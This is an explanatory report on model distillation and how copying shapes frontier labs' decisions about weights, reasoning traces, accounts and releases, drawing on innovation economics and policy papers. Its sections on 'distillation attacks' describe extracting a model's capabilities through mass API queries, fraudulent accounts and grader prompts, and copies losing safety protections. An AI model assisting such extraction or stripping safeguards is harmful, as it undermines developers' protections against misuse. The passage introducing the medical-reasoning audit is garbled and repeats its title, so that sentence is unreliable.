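# How fear of distillation shapes frontier AI labs' openness and safety practices

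## What output distillation is and what a developer can withhold

Output distillation means training one AI model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, wrote. Whoever trains the student needs only an account and a supply of prompts, not the teacher's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who can query a model can therefore copy part of what it does.

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI spend heavily on training their strongest models and then sell access to them, often through an API, which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. A rival can buy the same access and use the answers from the original model (the teacher) to train its own (the student). Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, pointed out that this gives providers a reason to hide word probabilities, shorten the reasoning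 that users see and restrict how people interact with a model. How well such restrictions protect the teacher depends on what the student picks up from it, which varies with the kind of output the student is trained on.

### Four forms of distillation

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the model's weights to make target text more probable.

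The original form of distillation uses the probabilities themselves. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to squeeze what a large, slow network had learned into a small one that was cheap to run. They trained the small network to match the whole spread of probabilities that the large one gave to the possible answers, which they called soft targets. The wrong answers matter here. A good image classifier gives a photo of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far tinier chance of being a carrot, and that difference contains information about how the classifier will treat pictures it has never met. To bring out such small numbers, Hinton and colleagues flattened the probabilities with a "temperature" $T$:

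$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score for answer $i$, and a higher $T$ brings the probabilities $q_i$ closer together. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 after learning to match the large network's soft targets. The large network made 67. In another test, the small network's training images included no 3s. With a single bias term corrected, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned the shape of a 3 from the probability of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

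For a language model, the same idea gives the student this loss at each token, where $h$ is the text so far and the sum runs over the vocabulary:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid h)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(v \mid h)$$

Matching token by token in this way requires the teacher's full probabilities and a shared tokenizer (the scheme for cutting text into tokens). *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that the strongest closed models usually provide neither. So developers mostly do this with their own models or with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

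Outsiders have to work from sampled answers. The method goes back to machine translation, where Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had the teacher translate the training set and then trained the student on those translations as the correct answers. The loss reduces to $-\log p_{\text{student}}(y \mid h)$, where $y$ is the one token the teacher wrote. The student doesn't see the rest of the teacher's distribution. Asking the same question many times recovers some of it, but each query costs money. *SODA* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning (further training on example prompts and answers) as the standard way to distil closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

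Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while working through a task, before its final answer. Training on them uses the same loss as training on answers, but each question comes with much more text, most of it intermediate work.

When the teacher serves as a grader, the student may never see a solution the teacher wrote. The student makes its own attempts, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests that had Claude mark answers against a rubric, supplying the reward signal for another model's training. A teacher's judgements can also be used simply to filter training data. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) had Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 web tasks and then judge which attempts had succeeded.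 Training a student with 9 billion weights on the 2,322 that passed raised its success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, from 31.0% to 41.5%.

### One problem in three formats

Suppose a function satisfies $f(xy) = f(x)/y$ for all positive $x$ and $y$, and $f(30) = 20$. What is $f(40)$? The table shows what a student model might receive from a teacher model that solves this problem.

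| Format | Text the student trains on |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 15 |
| Reasoning summary | Found the general form of the function, fixed its constant from f(30), then evaluated f(40). Answer: 15 |
| Full reasoning trace | Hmm, the rule links f(xy) to f(x). Try x = 1: f(y) = f(1)/y, so f(x) = k/x for some k. Then k/30 = 20, so k = 600, and f(40) = 600/40 = 15. Wait, check against the rule itself. 40 is 30 times 4/3, and 20 divided by 4/3 is 15. Good. Answer: 15 |

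Training on the bare answer makes the student more likely to output "15" after this question, but doesn't directly show it how to reach that answer. If the student can already solve such problems some of the time, many examples like this may strengthen whatever method it uses, or a shortcut that happens to work on the dataset. The summary adds the plan but omits the substitution $x = 1$, the step a weak student would be least likely to find. With the full trace, every step is a training target, including the decision to check the result by another method.

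A teacher acting as a grader would instead score the student's own attempts at the same problem. It would mark down an attempt that multiplies by 4/3 where it should divide, and so gets about 26.7, and mark up the attempt that reached 15. Arithmetic can be graded with an answer key, so a strong grader is more useful for tasks that have no key, such as judging whether code is well designed.

*Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model can learn from answers alone. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on questions that require combining several facts. When they trained it only on the correct final answers, its accuracy on fresh questions from the same dataset rose from 34.2% to 56.2%, but its accuracy on a related dataset fell from 51.6% to 47.9%. They then had a second model correct and fill in the small model's own reasoning drafts, and trained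 on the results. Accuracy reached 58.4% on the original dataset and 68.6% on the related one, though this method also changed how training weighted the final answer, so the drafts may not explain all of the improvement. Because the answers came from the dataset and not from a rival's model, the experiment tests the format of the training data more than it tests copying.

It is less obvious which part of a trace does the teaching. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, looked at the size of the weight updates that each token causes. For a token to which the student gives probability $p_y$, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the student's raw scores is

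$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

This quantity is close to zero when the student already predicts the token and large when it does not. Many of the unexpected tokens were self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Ding and colleagues rewrote traces to remove the self-talk and put each intermediate conclusion before its derivation, while keeping nearly all the content. A student with 32 billion weights scored 46.88% on a 2024 mathematics contest after training on the rewritten traces, and 54.17% after training on the originals. So some of the traces' value lies in the order and style of the reasoning, though most of it survived the rewrite.

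A student that can already reason may not need the trace at all. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, compared formats on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates everyday apps over many steps. Their student, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B, completed 7% of tasks at the start. They trained it on the actions of a larger open model, Qwen3.6-27B, with varying amounts of that model's reasoning attached:

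- with actions alone, it completed 18%
- with full reasoning traces, 29%
- with summaries of at most two sentences per step, 35%

The gap between summaries and full traces is within the noise on this benchmark, though the summaries averaged 26 tokens and the reasoning they replaced averaged 124. The student trained on full traces began 85% of its early reasoning passages with "The user", a habit of the teacher's, while students trained on actions or summaries mostly kept their own phrasing. The students' different starting points probably explain much of the contrast with Ding and colleagues' results. Ding's students had no training in long reasoning and had to learn it from the traces, whereas Qwen3-4B could already reason but needed to learn what to do next in a long task, which actions and short explanations can teach.

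Nor does a student that trains on traces necessarily end up reasoning well. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, a 2026 audit of medical students' models, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*

The student models answer medical exam questions. After Qwen3-32B trained on a teacher's traces, its accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.2%, but the share of faulty steps in its reasoning also rose, from 22.8% to 30.6%.

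### What makes distillation unauthorised

Most distillation is ordinary engineering. Anthropic says leading labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Savani and colleagues note that OpenAI has offered distillation as a service in its API. A lab distilling its own models can also use their full probabilities and internal activations, which an outside copier lacks.

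The industry's own definitions come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a February brief from a body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. It counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company, or when an open model's licence permits it. Adversarial distillation, in the brief's account, often involves covert or indirect access and a breach of the developer's terms. The methods it lists include:

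- prompting a model to write out its reasoning
- asking it to critique or grade other reasoning and explain the verdict
- collecting its answers as synthetic training data
- training a separate model to tell teacher from student, then rewarding the student for answers that pass as the teacher's

The brief concedes that people use every one of these methods for benign purposes too, which makes detection hard.

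Unauthorised distillation is best defined as output distillation that violates the teacher's terms or access rules, whatever the motive. Anthropic's complaint against three Chinese labs, for example, rests on its terms of service, its regional restrictions and the use of fraudulent accounts. Labs and government agencies also call the practice illicit, adversarial or malicious distillation, and the brief calls the people who do it "malicious actors". But a start-up that wants a cheaper coding assistant and a criminal who wants help with malware may break the same clause of the same contract, and they pose very different risks.

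### Safety training and external safeguards

Developers also object that copying removes protections. There are two kinds of protection, and distillation affects them differently. Safety training changes the model itself so that it refuses harmful requests and behaves as its developer intends. External safeguards operate outside the model and include filters on prompts and answers, account checks, and human review. Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is an external safeguard that finds and disrupts malicious operations that use Claude.

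Copying a model's answers does not copy the developer's external safeguards, so the student's owner can build new ones or do without. Safety training may carry over, because a student can learn from refusals as it can from any other text. But someone collecting coding or mathematics answers will see few refusals, so the student may have little to learn from. The Frontier Model Forum writes that distilled models learn little, if any, of the source model's safety training, and Savani and colleagues write that safe behaviour often fails to carry over. Anthropic's warning that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards is close to true by definition for external safeguards, but has to be tested by experiment for safety training.

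### What a developer can vary

A company that sells answers cannot withhold the answers from its customers, though it can alter them slightly to make them worse training material. Most other things are open to choice:

- Weights. Publishing them lets anyone run the model, retrain it and read off its full probabilities, with none of the developer's external safeguards in the way. Keeping them private leaves outsiders with whatever the API returns.
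- Word probabilities. An API can return them alongside the text, or leave them out. Leaving them out blocks the method of Hinton and colleagues but not training on sampled text.
- Reasoning traces. A developer can show the full trace, a reasoning summary or nothing. OpenAI's API, as Kopiczko and colleagues describe it, returns the reasoning in encrypted form with at most a summary.
- Records of use. The developer decides how much traffic to store, for how long, and who may inspect it. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Nobody can see that pattern without records that link requests.
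- Accounts. A developer can ask for proof of identity, or refuse whole countries, as Anthropic does with commercial access to Claude in China.
- Release. A developer can launch a model to everyone at once, give it to selected customers first, or keep it for internal use.

Restrictions on weights, probabilities and traces reduce what someone can learn from a single query, and they apply to honest customers as much as to copiers. Records, account checks and release decisions affect who can query a model and how long they can do so unnoticed. A developer can target these measures more narrowly if it can tell copiers from customers.

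## What innovation economics predicts when a product can be copied

Every measure that makes copying harder has a drawback for the developer. Hiding reasoning traces makes the product less useful, identity checks turn some customers away, and an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. Whether a measure is worthwhile depends on how much profit the developer would lose to a copy. Economists had studied that question in other industries long before anyone sold access to a language model.

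The standard answer comes from the economist David Teece's 1986 paper "Profiting from Technological Innovation." In a revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece asks why the company that invents something so often earns less from it than the companies that follow.

### Why innovators lose to imitators

EMI, a British company that sold records and electronics, brought the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973. The scanner was the greatest advance in radiology since X-rays, and Godfrey Hounsfield, the EMI engineer who developed it, shared a Nobel Prize in 1979. By then EMI had lost the market lead to two later entrants, Technicare and General Electric, and it soon left the business. Teece explains such outcomes with three concepts.

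The appropriability regime is the set of legal and technical conditions that determine how much of an innovation's profit its creator can keep. In a tight regime, the innovation is easy to protect, like the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. In a weak regime ("loose" in Teece's revised version), protection is almost impossible, as with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method that anyone can use after reading about it. Patents seldom make a regime tight, because rivals can often invent around them cheaply. Secrecy works only if a firm can release its product without revealing how it works. It also matters whether the knowledge is codified (written down) or tacit (possible to show but hard to put into words), because codified knowledge is easier to pass on and so leaks more easily.

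The stage the industry has reached also matters. Early on, firms compete with very different designs, and an imitator's improved version of the original may become the standard. Eventually one design becomes dominant, as the Model T Ford did among cars. Competition then moves to price, and large-scale production and distribution start to matter more than invention.

Complementary assets are what a firm needs besides the innovation to profit from it. They come in three kinds:

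- Generic assets need no tailoring. A factory that makes running shoes can use mostly general-purpose equipment.
- Specialised assets involve dependence in one direction: either the asset depends on the innovation or the innovation depends on the asset.
- Cospecialised assets involve dependence in both directions. Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair shops, and those shops had little use without the engine.

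An innovator can rent or buy generic assets from many suppliers. Specialised and cospecialised assets take investment that is worthless if the product fails, so suppliers hesitate to commit and contracts are hard to write. So if the technology is easy to imitate and the design has settled, profit goes to whoever already controls these assets. EMI's scanner was more sophisticated than anything hospitals were used to, so they needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't provide. General Electric and Technicare already had the service staff, salespeople and reputation, and they could take the scanner apart and copy its essential features once it was on the market.

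The IBM PC of 1981 is the opposite case. Its parts were ordinary, but software writers and shops expected the machine to last because it came from IBM. IBM also published technical information about it, and by mid-1983 other companies offered at least 3,000 products for it. The same openness later let makers of compatible machines take some of IBM's market.

Teece concludes from these cases that an innovator in a tight regime can license its technology and let others manufacture and sell the product. In a weak regime, it should own the critical assets if it can afford to, because a partner who controls them may copy the technology and become a better-placed competitor. Even the right strategy may fail if someone else already owns the bottleneck asset. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel's review of later research likewise treats the interaction between the regime and specialised assets as critical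 to whether innovators profit.

### Selling information reveals it

Kenneth Arrow had identified a more basic difficulty in 1962. A buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. This problem arises in the sale itself, before any factory or sales force is involved. Winter's *The Logic of Appropriability* traces the problem of profiting from knowledge from Joseph Schumpeter through Arrow to Teece.

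*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a survey in which about 650 American research managers rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well different methods protect an innovation from copying. For new products, sales and service efforts averaged 5.6 and lead time, the period in which an innovator sells something that rivals cannot yet match, averaged 5.4. Patents averaged 4.3 and secrecy 3.6. For new production processes, which a firm can keep in-house, secrecy rose to 4.3 and patents fell to 3.5, while lead time was still highest at 5.1.

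Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 manufacturing research laboratories in 1994 and asked for what share of their innovations each method had worked:

| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

The surveys used different scales, so only their rankings are comparable. Patents ranked below lead time in both, while secrecy as a way to protect products rose from near the bottom in the 1980s to nearly tied for first in the later survey. The rankings reflect managers' judgements about manufacturing, decades before language models, but the distinction between processes and products carries over well to AI labs, which can keep their training process secret but have to show customers their product, the model's answers.

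### A model sold by API

An API solves much of Arrow's original problem, because a customer can try a model on real work and decide what it is worth without receiving the weights. But every answer the seller provides is also training material. A copier gains almost nothing from a single answer but may gain a great deal from a large collection of answers to well-chosen questions. The seller can't see how its answers are used, so it can't charge copiers more per answer than other customers.

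In Teece's account of petrochemical licensing, licensees run their plants on a catalyst that only the innovator knows how to make, and analysing the catalyst's structure doesn't reveal how to produce it. A licensee who breaks the contract can lose its supply. A model behind an API looks similar, since the weights stay secret and the provider can close an account. But running a chemical plant doesn't teach anyone to make the catalyst, while a customer can use a model's answers to train a substitute. Much of what a model can do is tacit, in that even its developer couldn't write it down, but sampling turns some of it into text.

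Variant's *License to Distill*, an analysis on a technology investor's website, concludes that a copyright suit by Anthropic over Claude's outputs would probably fail. So the appropriability regime for a frontier model is fairly tight for weights and training methods, but weak for whatever a student model can learn from its answers.

It is harder to say whether language models have reached a dominant design. The leading labs sell similar products, often billed by the token, and prices are falling. *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点* (陈, 2026), a Tencent News report on Anthropic's finances, puts the price businesses actually paid per million tokens at $1.15 in March 2026 and $0.68 some months later. These conditions resemble Teece's later stage, in which complementary assets decide who profits. But cheaper computing would also lower prices, and customers still switch to whichever model works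 best, as they would in the earlier stage.

Several recent papers apply Teece's framework to AI, mostly to companies that build products on top of someone else's model. *Going Headless* (2026), a study of AI firms that serve a single industry, treats complementary assets as the main source of lasting profit once others can freely replicate an innovation. According to *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), many AI products can already be replicated this way, because general-purpose models can approximate tasks such as summarising and drafting. Frontier labs therefore threaten application companies much as distillers threaten frontier labs. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) extends the argument to models themselves. If models become interchangeable, profit should go to whoever controls the assets a business needs to deploy one, and the paper finds that those assets are spread across many providers.

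### Which complementary assets a copier lacks

**Computing capacity.** Distillation cuts the cost of developing a model, but serving it to many customers still takes data centres. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts Anthropic's committed spending on computing services and leases at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion, perhaps by counting more kinds of obligation. Few copiers could match either sum, but they may not need to. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which treats computing, data and organisational know-how as separate sources of advantage, notes that firms can increasingly rent computing.

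The Chinese lab Moonshot AI shows how this can work for any challenger, whether or not it has copied anyone. According to 陈, Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and published the weights less than two weeks later. Few businesses could afford the hardware to run it, so Moonshot negotiated with cloud companies for up to 30% of revenue. By 18 September, Amazon was selling access to K3.

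Computing therefore looks like one of Teece's generic assets, except that Teece expected those to be easy to obtain. Advanced chips are scarce, and the United States restricts their export to China. Teece described how governments could shift profit towards domestic firms by denying foreign innovators the complementary assets they need, and chip controls use the same method against possible imitators.

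Anthropic doesn't own much of its distribution. 陈 cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 40% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came through cloud platforms, which take a cut and also sell competing models. The coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot resell Claude to programmers while competing with Anthropic's Claude Code. Teece warned about partners in this position. A copy can be sold in the same cloud catalogue as the original model, and the platform earns money from both.

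**User data.** A provider can see what its customers ask for and where they get stuck, subject to its privacy terms. A copier sees only the answers to its own prompts, so it doesn't know which questions matter most to paying customers or whether the answers solved their problems. *Black Box Absorption* (2025) uses Arrow and Teece to describe how people who discuss new ideas with a chatbot disclose them to a company that already has the data, computing power and distribution to exploit them. This advantage protects a lab mainly from small copiers, because a large technology company with a popular chatbot has user data of its own.

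**Integration.** Once a business has built a model into its software and compliance checks, replacing it takes work. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months while switching costs last longer, and that open-weight rivals don't reproduce Anthropic's integration with large companies. Other figures in 陈's report suggest that switching costs protect Anthropic unevenly. In one week of September 2026, developers using OpenRouter, a marketplace for many models, spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in two and a half years. These developers can switch by editing a few lines of configuration, while large companies have to repeat security reviews and rewrite workflows. Among American businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp, Anthropic still had more paying customers than OpenAI.

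Customers can spend much more without being locked in. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. But 83% of its 2025 revenue came from usage-based billing, so a customer who finds something better can cut its spending without breaking a contract.

**Trust.** Teece thought IBM's reputation might be its greatest cospecialised asset. For AI, *Redrawing the AI Map* singles out assets that let a customer defend a decision after something goes wrong. A hospital or bank might want records of what the system did and a supplier that will answer for it. An unknown company with a copied model can't offer much of this. But open weights weaken the advantage, because a customer that runs a model on its own computers has less need to trust the supplier with its data.

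A start-up with a copied model therefore lacks user data, integration and trust, and has to rent its computing and distribution. A large technology company may already have most of these. Osmonbekov (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba used fake accounts to extract Claude's capabilities and train competing systems. Alibaba already runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, so its position is closer to General Electric's than to a start-up's. A copy would take few sales from Anthropic within China, where Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude, but it would take sales if it competed for customers elsewhere or reached a market before Anthropic did.

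### How much lead time pays for a model

Suppose a model costs $1,000 million to develop and stays on sale for twelve months. It earns $150 million a month before a comparable copy appears and $40 million a month afterwards. These figures are invented, and they count profit before development costs. If the copy appears after $L$ months, the developer's net profit in millions is

$$150L + 40(12 - L) - 1000$$

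Setting this to zero gives $110L = 520$, so the developer needs about 4.7 months of lead time to break even. It loses $520 million with no lead and makes $800 million if no copy appears during the year.

More generally, let $D$ be the development cost, $T$ the months on sale, $M$ the monthly profit before the copy and $m$ the monthly profit after it. The break-even lead is

$$L^* = \frac{D - mT}{M - m}$$

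Complementary assets, such as loyal customers and good integration, raise $m$, the monthly profit after copying. If they raise it from $40 million to $60 million, the break-even lead falls from 4.7 months to 3.1. At about $83 million, the developer recovers its costs even if the copy appears on the first day.

Restricting a product can lengthen a lab's lead but also drive customers away. Suppose a copy would appear after four months without restrictions, and after six if the lab hid its model's reasoning. Customers who relied on that reasoning would leave or spend less, which would reduce profit in every month of the year.

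| | Lead time | Profit before development costs | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4 months | $920m | –$80m |
| Restriction that cuts monthly profit by 10% | 6 months | $1,026m | $26m |
| Restriction that cuts monthly profit by 20% | 6 months | $912m | –$88m |

A restriction that delays the copy by two months is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 19% of monthly profit. For a weaker restriction that delays it by half a month, the limit is about 6%. A modest loss of revenue can cause a larger percentage loss of profit, because much of a lab's spending on data centres and staff doesn't fall when customers leave.

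Restrictions are worth even less when rivals can catch up through their own research. If a rival would match the model independently after five months, delaying copies to six months extends the developer's lead by only one month, and the developer should give up at most about 11% of profit for that delay. The September shift to OpenAI shows how quickly an ordinary competitor can end a lead. A lab that blames distillation for all its lost lead time will give up too much profit to prevent it.

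The development cost also stops affecting the decision once the lab has spent it. The developer then compares only $920 million with what it would earn under the restriction. The $1,000 million matters earlier, when the lab and its investors decide whether to build the model. If they expect copies to arrive too soon, they may build a cheaper model or none. This is the economic case for preventing copying, and it depends on copies being fast to make and close to the original. Anthropic does describe distillation as a way to gain capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, but a competitor can acquire some of a model's capabilities more easily than it can take $110 million a month from the developer.

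### Copying as a risk to investors

Anthropic had to describe this risk to potential investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before first selling stock to the public. The filing is dated 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counts about 94 pages of risks out of roughly 300.

According to Zhou's summary in *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that third parties have tried to copy, distil, extract or reverse-engineer its models, including through systematic API queries, and may keep trying. It says this could make its products less distinctive and help competitors launch cheaper ones. In terms of the worked example, a copy would end the lead sooner and lower the profit that follows. Anthropic adds that competitors could reproduce its models' capabilities without its safety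 controls, and that state-backed spies may try to steal the weights.

The passage confirms that Anthropic regards distillation as a commercial problem as well as a security problem, but it doesn't establish how much money is at stake. Zhou's summary gives no estimate of lost sales. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so they have reason to include threats that may never cost them much.

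Mowshowitz focuses on a different part of the filing. In his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use its models to build better models, and it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. A model that does research inside the company creates value without releasing any answers to outsiders, so the company gives up less by holding it back than the worked example implies.

### Predictions that evidence can test

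If fear of copying drives developers' decisions, they should become more secretive about whatever helps a copier more than it helps a customer. Reasoning traces are an obvious candidate, since many customers want only the answer. Training methods are another, because customers don't need them. Developers should be more open about information that customers would pay a lot for or that would teach a copier little.

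Innovation economics also predicts that developers will release some models later or to fewer people. A copier can't start collecting a model's answers until it has access, so delay helps most when copying is quick and the developer can use the model profitably in the meantime. Selected customers with signed contracts are safer than anonymous accounts, but turning other customers away reduces sales.

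Innovation economics predicts that developers will invest in assets that keep earning money after a copy appears, such as computing capacity, tools that customers build into their work, and a reputation for reliability. Developers with few such assets may instead publish their model weights to attract cloud companies and software makers, much as IBM opened its PC to outside suppliers.

Each of these patterns has other possible causes. A lab might hide reasoning because it contains harmful material, delay a model because it is dangerous, or buy computing capacity because demand is growing. Two sharper predictions would help distinguish fear of copying from these causes. Labs that fear copying should tighten restrictions soon after they discover it, mostly on the outputs that copiers collect. Among labs with equally capable models, those with stronger complementary assets should restrict less,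 because they lose less when a copy appears. Concern about misuse is a less convincing explanation if a lab limits harmless material as much as dangerous material.

### Harm to third parties

Teece's framework describes how innovators, imitators and owners of complementary assets divide the profit from an innovation. It leaves out third parties who may be harmed. A copied model that helps criminals write malware could do great damage even if the original developer loses no customers, while a copied model that drafts emails might cost the developer a lot of money and harm nobody else. A developer that considers only its own profit will therefore spend too little on preventing the malware and too much on protecting its email business.

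Copying can also benefit outsiders. *Black Box Absorption* notes that the spread of knowledge benefits society even as it reduces what the originator earns. Customers gain from lower prices whether the competitor is a distiller or an independent lab. In the worked example, some of the $110 million a month that the developer loses goes to customers as lower prices and some goes to the copier as profit, so it isn't all a loss to society. Society loses out later if labs respond by developing fewer good models, or if the copies cause harm.

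Investor disclosures have a similar gap. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. The filing does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted by Nolan), but its purpose is to tell shareholders how such events might affect their investment.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This lets them legally accept lower profit to prevent harm, but doesn't specify how much lower. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A developer doesn't have to sacrifice profit to adopt a restriction that protects both revenue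 and the public, so adopting one is weak evidence of which it values more.

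## Three views on how developers should respond to copying

People who agree that rivals copy frontier models still disagree about what the developers should do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government want to restrict copying as far as they can. Their critics, who include builders of open models, would stop copiers from using fake accounts but leave everyone free to learn from what a model writes. A third view is that if copiers can learn from any answer good enough to sell, hiding a model's reasoning does little to stop them and deprives honest users of information they need.

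### The case for restriction

Nobody in this camp objects to distillation in general. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method, and *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in October 2026, treats authorisation as the key distinction. The fullest argument comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in its June 2026 paper *Adversarial Distillation*. CNAS uses "adversarial distillation" only for unauthorised copying at scale on behalf of a foreign adversary or a company under its control, so the definition excludes an American start-up that breaks a developer's terms of service.

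The camp makes three arguments, which are independent enough that a reader could accept one and reject the others.

According to the security argument, copying is dangerous even when the copier only wants a cheaper product. American developers build protections around dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A copier acquires the abilities, probably without the protections, and can then pass them to an army or a surveillance agency. If the copier publishes the student model's weights, anyone can have them. The Frontier Model Forum says that a student model that learns to write and run code over long tasks may also become useful for hacking. CNAS mentions Volt Typhoon, a group that gained footholds in critical American infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon, which breached major telecommunications carriers. It expects such groups to become faster and harder to detect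 if Chinese models match the hacking skills of Claude Mythos or GPT-5.5.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols, as ASIS International reported. This differs slightly from Anthropic's worry that protections fail to carry over. The owner of any model can retrain it to remove protections, whether or not the model began as a copy, so Kratsios's point is partly an argument about open weights.

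The export-control argument is that distillation eases the shortage of computing power that American chip controls create for Chinese labs. When these labs distil an American model, American data centres produce the training data, and the labs can use their own chips for something else. CNAS adds that one lab's gains spread, because other Chinese developers can freely distil from that lab's model. It also thinks AI may soon speed up AI research, in which case a small gain now could grow into a large one. In a June letter about Alibaba, Anthropic warned that distillation would help China reach the level of the company's Mythos Preview model sooner, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

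Anthropic also thinks that distillation misleads people about the chip controls. Observers see Chinese labs advancing quickly and conclude that the controls have failed, when in Anthropic's view much of that progress depends on American models. Anthropic adds that copying on this scale also takes advanced chips, so the controls still help. These claims are in slight tension, because copying that needs a lot of computing power is a poor way around a shortage of chips. Both can be true if distillation saves a lab a good part of the computing it would otherwise need, but not most of it.

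The investment argument is that someone has to pay for frontier research, and copying reduces the return. OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, according to a memo described by the Taipei Times (2026). US authorities estimate the lost revenue at billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the claims of distillation hold, open models are largely "hitchhiking" on the closed labs' spending. Artzi also asks where the money for open models would otherwise come from, since training them takes far more hardware and energy than traditional open-source software did.

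In his memorandum, as quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios concedes that copies do not match the original's full performance. He is concerned that they can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. That may be enough to support the investment argument, since a copy can take customers by looking good in a comparison, but not the security argument, which depends on the copy being able to do something dangerous.

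CNAS openly explains why it is uncertain how much Chinese labs gain from copying. A proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. But outsiders don't have the model, its other training data or the copied answers, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, but that could be because copying works best on those subjects or because Chinese labs simply concentrated on the skills that earn money.

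CNAS therefore infers the value of the campaigns from companies' behaviour. Capable companies in a fiercely competitive market keep running large, complicated campaigns, so the campaigns are presumably worth it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much the companies gain. Queries probably cost far less than a training run, so even a modest improvement could justify them. CNAS thinks policymakers should act on the evidence they have.

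Developers can act against copying by looking for suspicious traffic, verifying accounts more strictly and sharing what they find. Anthropic is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers. CNAS wants the government to help, first by clarifying that rivals may lawfully share warning signs. It then wants sanctions on proxy resellers (services that hide who is using a model), which could eventually extend to the Chinese labs.

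### The case for protecting access and leaving learning free

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, accepts that mass copying deserves a response but denies that it is theft. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A distiller doesn't break in and take weights or source code. It receives answers, which are the kind of thing any customer receives.
2. Copyright, patents and trade secrets give a developer little or no claim over what another model learns from those answers.
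3. Copiers often break the terms of service, but if every such breach were theft, the word would have no limits.
4. Copiers do their clearest wrong when they lie about who they are or return through a new account after a ban. Developers and prosecutors can go after that conduct directly.
5. New property rights in a model's answers would let companies that learned from everyone else prevent others from learning from them.

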